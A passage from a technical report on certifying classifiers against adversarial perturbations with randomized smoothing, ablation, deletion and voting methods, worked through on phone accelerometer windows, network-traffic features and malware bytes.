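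People walk at different rates, so a fixed noise distribution has to cover a band of frequencies. With the stronger noise on all frequencies from 0.5 to 3 Hz, the average rises to 0.88 m/s², still well below 1.35. Real steps also contain sharper components at higher frequencies, which a delay changes more. Measuring each walker's step rate and concentrating the noise there would require less noise, but the noise would then depend on the input.

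### Choosing the noise for each input

*ANCER* makes this kind of choice by searching, for each input, for the diagonal covariance matrix that gives the certified ellipsoid the largest volume. The ellipsoid must also contain the best ball available from equal noise at that input. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained as Cohen and colleagues did, *ANCER* correctly classified 77% of images with a certified Euclidean radius of at least 0.5, compared with 62% when one noise level was chosen per image and 51% with fixed noise. The Euclidean radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

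Such a certificate is invalid without a further step. The proof at an input x shows that a neighbour x′ would get the same answer under the noise chosen for x. But the deployed classifier uses noise chosen for x′, which the proof does not cover.

In high dimension, even a small difference in noise level matters. Noise of level 0.5 on 600 readings almost always has a Euclidean length close to 12.2, while at level 0.55 the length is close to 13.5. Suppose a base classifier returns A within a distance of 12.86 from x and B everywhere else. At noise level 0.5, it returns A on about 96% of the noisy copies of x, which certifies a radius of about 0.87. If a method used noise level 0.55 at a neighbour extremely close to x, the classifier would return A on only about 6% of the copies, so the method would return B.

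*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) develops a valid certificate for noise levels that vary with the input, but in high dimensions the level can change only very slowly from one point to the next. The method works well for small and medium-sized problems, though it has limited potential to improve on a constant noise level.

Eiras and colleagues instead keep a memory of earlier inputs and their certified regions, so that later answers stay consistent with certificates already issued. They report results with this memory included and count the method as abstaining whenever two certified regions intersect. They saw few intersections, but acknowledge that the outcome can depend on the order of the inputs and that running time grows with the size of the memory. A phone that classifies ten-second windows all day would add 8,640 regions to the memory.

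The order in which windows arrive also matters for security. If an attacker's altered window arrives first, the memory ensures that the clean original would get the same answer afterwards. But if the original had arrived instead, the method would have chosen noise for it afresh and might have answered differently, so the certificate does not show that the attack left the answer unchanged. An engineer can avoid this by choosing one covariance matrix on separate data and using it for every window.

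### Discarding directions that the data hardly use

The projected smoothing of Pfrommer and colleagues certifies a region that resembles an ellipsoid, but is infinitely long in the directions the projection discards. They use principal component analysis to keep the directions along which the training data vary most. As a rule of thumb, they suggest keeping enough to account for 95% to 99% of the variance. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, keeping 150 of 3,072 dimensions gave an accuracy of 91.4%, against 92.6% for ordinary smoothing.

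They discard the rest because networks remain vulnerable there. They attacked an unprotected CIFAR-10 network using only directions that carry 1% of the variance. The attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one when it could change each pixel by roughly four times as much. People could still easily recognise the altered images.

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) restricts the smoothing noise to a subspace that the data lie close to. This noise alone gives no protection against changes outside the subspace, so the classifier must also ignore those changes. Pfrommer and colleagues ensure this by first projecting the input onto the subspace.

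For walking data, an engineer might keep only frequencies up to 5 Hz, which leaves 101 of the 200 dimensions in each channel. The certificate then covers a vibration recorded at 8 Hz, however strong it is. But if the sensor takes 20 readings a second and doesn't filter out high frequencies before sampling, a real vibration at 18 Hz is recorded as one at 2 Hz, and the projection keeps it.

The projection also does not raise the guaranteed limit per reading for a given noise level and pA. A constant offset lies entirely within the low frequencies, so the worst case in Kumar and colleagues' proof still applies.

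### A separate radius for each feature

Network-traffic classifiers often receive a list of features instead of raw packets. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a certification framework for these classifiers that adapts the smoothing noise to the classifier's decision boundary. The features are highly heterogeneous, as *BARS* emphasises, so a single radius fits them poorly. A related method, *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024), reports a separate radius for each feature, R₁, …, R_d.

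Such a list is easy to misread because each radius holds only if the other features stay the same. Suppose a flow of packets has three features, with independent Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 5 packets for the packet count, 40 bytes for the mean packet length and 0.2 seconds for the duration. With pA = 0.99, the separate radii are 11.6 packets, 93 bytes and 0.47 seconds. If all three features change by the same fraction of their radii, the limits fall to 6.7 packets, 54 bytes and 0.27 seconds.

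An attacker cannot edit the features directly, only the traffic. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) lists ways to do this, such as padding packets, delaying them or inserting dummy packets. If a flow has 100 packets with a mean length of 500 bytes, inserting 20 dummy packets of 60 bytes raises the count by 20 and lowers the mean length by 73 bytes. This one simple action puts the flow well outside the certified set. If the total number of bytes is a fourth feature, the set also includes combinations of feature values that no traffic could produce, in which the total changes but the packet count and mean length do not.

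In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) criticise uniform limits for the same reason in malware detection, credit scoring and spam filtering, where features depend on one another. They train models on perturbations that reflect these dependencies and report better certification with non-uniform bounds. A certificate that covers impossible vectors is still valid, but including them can make the certified radius unnecessarily small.

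Sensor features have similar constraints. A window can have any mean together with any non-negative standard deviation, because shifting and rescaling a varying window can produce every such pair. But these two features determine the root mean square, so if it is added as a third feature, independent noise on all three would mostly produce combinations that no window has.

### Exact certificates for decision stumps

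A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. An ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and, with two classes, predicts one class if the average exceeds one half and the other if it doesn't. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, calculate pA exactly for such a model, so their certificate has no sampling error.

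The algorithm first combines all stumps that use the same feature. Because the noise on each feature is independent, the combined scores are independent too. The algorithm rounds these scores to a grid, then goes through the features one at a time, updating the probability of every possible running total. Certifying a model with more than 500 stumps on about 2,000 images of handwritten twos and sixes took 1.2 seconds in total. At a Euclidean radius of 0.8, the model was certifiably correct on 89.6% of these images, compared with 23.0% for the previous method for tree-based models.

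The method also handles categorical features, such as where a person says they carry their phone, without adding noise to them. For each feature, it finds how far a false entry could push the score in the wrong direction. It then adds up the largest of these effects, one for each permitted false entry, and recalculates pA with the score shifted by that total.

Consider a small model that separates movement from rest. It uses the standard deviations of the vertical and forward channels, which are 2 and 1.5 m/s² in this window, and the stated phone position:

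| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Vertical standard deviation | 0.9 above 1 m/s², otherwise 0.2 |
| Forward standard deviation | 0.8 above 1 m/s², otherwise 0.3 |
| Phone position | 0.6 for trousers, 0.4 for hand |

The model reports movement if the scores add up to more than 1.5. With noise of 0.5 m/s² on both standard deviations and the phone in the trousers, the total is too low only if both noisy values fall to 1 or below. That makes pA 0.9964 and the radius 1.34 m/s². If the position may be false, the worst case is "hand", where the model reports movement only if the noisy vertical value stays above 1, which lowers pA to 0.977 and the radius to 1.00 m/s². The joint certificate covers a false position together with any changes to the two standard deviations whose combined norm is below 1.00 m/s².

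For this model, the feature radius converts directly into a guarantee about the signal. Changing a channel of 200 readings by a Euclidean norm r moves its standard deviation by at most r/√200. The certificate therefore covers every change to the recording with norm below 14.1, including any change of up to 0.70 m/s² in every reading. This per-reading limit does not shrink as the number of readings grows. The results of Kumar, Blum and Yang and their colleagues do not rule this out, because they concern guarantees that must hold for every base classifier, and this classifier uses only two standard deviations computed from the readings.

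## Dropped, inserted and corrupted readings: certificates that count

A loose connector can turn a reading into 0 or 150 m/s², and a lost radio packet removes readings. Limits on the size of each change do not suit such faults, but an engineer may know that they affect only a few readings. The perturbation set then contains every window that differs by any amount from the original in at most k readings. This section's worked figures on sensor data, the extension to continuous readings and the counting version of the streaming bound are original to this report.

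### One dropped reading

Suppose a sensor drops the third of ten readings. Every later reading shifts one place earlier, and the next reading, a 7, takes the tenth place.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Received | 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Eight of the ten readings now differ, and the Euclidean distance is √193 ≈ 13.9. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-element deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Here it is only 2, for deleting the 4 and inserting a 7 at the end. DTW also tolerates the shift, but the DTW distance still grows with the size of any mismatch.

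Counting changed positions therefore suits wrong values, while lost or duplicated readings call for an edit distance.

### Hiding readings at random

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, certify against wrong values by hiding most of the input. For each vote of the smoothed classifier, their method keeps m randomly chosen readings and replaces the rest with a marker for "missing".

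For the proof, make the same random choice in the original and the corrupted window. If the choice includes none of the k corrupted readings, the two samples are identical and the base classifier votes the same way on both. With 200 readings, the probability of this is

q = C(200 − k, m) / C(200, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only the remaining share of samples, 1 − q, can change their votes. The prediction therefore stays the same if pA − (1 − q) > ½.

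| Readings retained (m) | q for k = 1 | q for k = 5 | q for k = 10 | Largest certified k at pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.880 | 0.772 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.772 | 0.591 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.587 | 0.340 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.233 | 0.052 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0 |

The method has to hide more than half of the readings to certify even one corruption. The table also applies to the phone's 200 time steps when the three channels at each step are counted together as one reading, just as Levine and Feizi count a colour pixel once however many of its channels change.

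The base classifier must distinguish a hidden reading from a real zero, which is an ordinary value on a horizontal accelerometer axis. Levine and Feizi encode each pixel value s, scaled between 0 and 1, as the pair (s, 1 − s), and a hidden pixel as (0, 0). On MNIST digits, retaining 45 of 784 pixels gave about 97% accuracy and a median certificate of 8 pixels. Retaining 5 pixels reduced accuracy to about 32%.

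### Separate models for separate readings

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, assign each feature to exactly one of several models and let the models vote, which requires no random sampling. One corrupted feature can change at most one vote. If 17 of 21 models vote for walking and 4 for jogging, each changed vote cuts the lead of 13 by at most two, so six corrupted readings cannot alter the result.

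This guarantee has no sampling error and takes one run per model, whereas the ablation method used for comparison takes up to 100,000. It also holds if an attacker corrupted the same features throughout the training data. That matters in the motivating example, a network in which a different sensor measures each feature and an attacker controls one sensor.

In one test, models had to predict a temperature to within 3°C from 128 weather features. The median certificate from Hammoudeh and Lowd's method covered 4 corrupted features, against 1 for an improved version of randomised ablation, with similar accuracy (76.1% and 75.2%). Their method used decision trees, which do not work well with ablation, but it kept its advantage when they restricted it to linear models.

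Regularly spaced pixels worked better than random ones on images, but dividing accelerometer readings at regular intervals can hide a periodic signal. If 20 models each received every 20th reading, each would get one reading per second, and a walking wave that repeats every second would look constant.

### Deleting readings at random

Neither method handles dropped readings, because losing an early one changes the value at almost every later position. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead gives certificates in terms of edit distance. It deletes each element independently with probability p, closes the gaps and passes the shortened sequence to the base classifier. The votes determine the prediction, as before.

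The proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of elements that appears in both sequences in the same order. If random deletion removes everything outside it, the same shortened sequences can result from either input. For r substitutions this happens with probability pʳ, so pA can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. Huang and colleagues show that no other mix of r edits gives a worse bound, as long as the bound stays positive. The certified Levenshtein radius is therefore the largest whole number r with

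pA − 1 + pʳ ≥ ½.

At p = 0.9 and pA = 0.99, r is 6, the same as for ablation with 20 of 200 readings retained. For a window of fixed length, the proof also covers some changes beyond this radius. If six readings disappear and six new ones enter at the end, the Levenshtein distance can be 12, but the certificate still holds because only six elements of each window lie outside the common subsequence.

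Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers insert, delete or overwrite bytes in a program file. They smoothed MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes:

| Data set | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
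| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

The smoothed model was correct with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes on 91% of Sleipnir2 files. Checking every file within that distance of a single input would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. The median radii are at or close to the largest values the formula allows (138 at a deletion rate of 99.5%), so the radius for a typical file depends far more on the deletion rate than on the model's confidence.

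The researchers raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, without losing accuracy, by moving the voting threshold. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the formula gives a radius that large only if about 5% of the votes or fewer are enough to flag a file. A fall detector could also raise an alarm on a small share of the votes, since missing a fall is worse than a false alarm.

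A program file is so long that it stays recognisable after losing 99.5% of its bytes. The median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of the file size. In a 200-reading window, even a 90% deletion rate leaves about 20 readings, separated by unknown gaps averaging half a second, which destroys most of the rhythm of a step. Ablation preserves the timing because the classifier knows where each retained reading belongs.

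Huang and colleagues also let chunks count as single elements. If a phone sends packets of ten time steps, a window contains 20 packets, and each retained packet preserves half a second of continuous signal. At a deletion rate of 80% and pA = 0.95, the certificate covers the loss of two packets, or one second of data, and the addition of two new packets at the end.

Later work has concentrated on text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer inputs, which increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average. This would not help with fixed-length windows. The method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) needs only one run of a specially trained convolutional network to certify an input, but its verified accuracy on news articles was 38.8% at one edit and 13.9% at two.

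### When readings are continuous

*RS-Del* assumes a finite alphabet, such as the 256 possible byte values. Its proof sums over the positions that survive deletion rather than over possible values, so it also holds for real-valued readings. However, readings must match exactly to belong to the common subsequence. A tiny error in every reading leaves the two windows with no common subsequence, so the certificate does not cover electronic noise or a second recording of the same walk.

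Rounding to whole m/s² helps only partly, because an error of 0.04 can still change the rounded value of any reading within 0.04 of a rounding boundary. If readings are evenly spread, about 8% of them are that close, or 16 in 200, which is more than the six that the certificate allows.

Some edit distances for real-valued series treat two readings as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance. There appears to be no published certificate for such a distance, though one may exist under another name. The proofs above can be chained to produce one for windows of fixed length. For each vote, keep exactly 20 random time steps, close the gaps and add Gaussian noise to the 60 retained numbers. Suppose k time steps are lost, k arbitrary ones enter, and every other reading is off by at most e. The prediction stays the same if

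Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − e√60/σ) − (1 − q) > ½,

where q is the probability from the ablation table. The first term allows for the small errors and the second for the lost time steps. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and k = 3, e can be as large as 0.10 m/s². The hard part would be training a classifier that reaches pA = 0.99 on 20 noisy time steps without their times.

### Overlapping windows in a stream

If a 200-reading window moves forward one reading at a time, each reading belongs to 200 successive windows, so one corrupted reading can spoil 200 predictions. Certifying a single window does not account for this. An attacker can also wait for the most damaging moment.

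Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, certify average performance over the whole stream. Their model makes each prediction from the latest w items, where an item may be a short block of readings. It adds noise to the items once and runs once, without a majority vote. If an attacker changes the items by an average distance of at most ε, expected average performance falls by at most

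w · ψ(ε), with ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance. The proof first shows that changing one item by a distance d alters the expected performance on any one window by at most ψ(d). Each item appears in at most w windows, which gives the factor w. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ over all items is at most ψ of the average distance. The attacker may therefore spend the budget unevenly, and the length of the stream does not matter.

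The same bound holds for an attacker who can alter an item differently in every window that contains it, with ε now averaged over all the altered copies. Access to the software's memory would allow such changes, whereas tampering at the sensor changes an item only once.

The activity-recognition experiment used accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of six activities, sampled at 50 Hz. Each item held five seconds of six channels, or 1,500 numbers, and each window held two items. Kumar and colleagues standardised the signals and added noise with standard deviations from 4 to 10, far stronger than the signals. At σ = 4, an average change of norm 1 per item can lower expected accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Spread evenly over an item's 1,500 numbers, a change of that size shifts each reading by 0.026 standard deviations. At σ = 10 the limit falls to 8 points, but the classifier has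 to work with noisier inputs.

In the speech experiment, the model had to use two items of 4,000 samples each to recognise the spoken digits zero to nine among background noise. On both tasks, the smoothed models' accuracy under attack stayed above the certified level, and shorter windows gave stronger certificates. The attacks were greedy, altering only the newest item or only the current window when this would cause an error within the remaining budget. A better-planned attack might bring accuracy closer to the certified level.

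These experiments use Euclidean distance, but the theorem also holds for other distances. If the distance is 1 for a corrupted reading and 0 for an intact one, ε is the share of corrupted readings. If the model blanks out each reading with probability 0.9, average performance falls by at most 0.1 · w · ε. With w = 200 and one corrupted reading in 1,000, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. Without blanking, those readings could affect 20% of the predictions.

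A guarantee on the average does not protect any particular prediction. At σ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the activity model loses at most 2 points of accuracy. Over 1,000 items, though, the attacker can use the total budget of 100 entirely on the five seconds in which someone falls. The average may be what matters for a step counter, but a fall detector needs a certificate for each window, with a limit on how much that window can change.

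### Missing and compromised sensors

A faulty sensor can corrupt every reading it supplies, so the engineer has to count sensors instead of readings. Hammoudeh and Lowd's voting method can do this if each model receives a different channel. With three models, a unanimous vote withstands one compromised channel, but each model has to recognise the activity from a single axis.

*MMCert* (2024) samples separately from each type of input and applies this to emotion recognition and road segmentation. On a phone, it could keep 20 of 200 accelerometer steps and 10 of 200 gyroscope steps. If two steps of each are corrupt, a sample avoids all four with probability 0.810 × 0.902 ≈ 0.73, so any pA above 0.77 is enough for a certificate. *COMMIT* (2024) also certifies systems with several sensors (cameras and laser scanners), but against transformations such as rotation rather than a number of corrupted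 readings.

Other recent work on sensor failures measures robustness by testing. *FlowPath* (2025) compares classifiers on PAMAP2, a collection of activity recordings, with 10% to 50% of sensors missing. One classifier, Raindrop, fell from 76.7% to 47.2% accuracy over that range. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests ten kinds of failure, one sensor at a time, and leaves correlated failures to future work. In *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (2024), an ensemble lost the least performance as more sensors went missing.

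If the software can detect which channels are missing, an engineer can check a complete test window without smoothing. Six channels give only 22 combinations with at most two missing, so running a deterministic model on all 22 shows whether any of them changes the prediction for that window. A deployed system that receives only four channels cannot run the same check, because the readings from the other two are unavailable.
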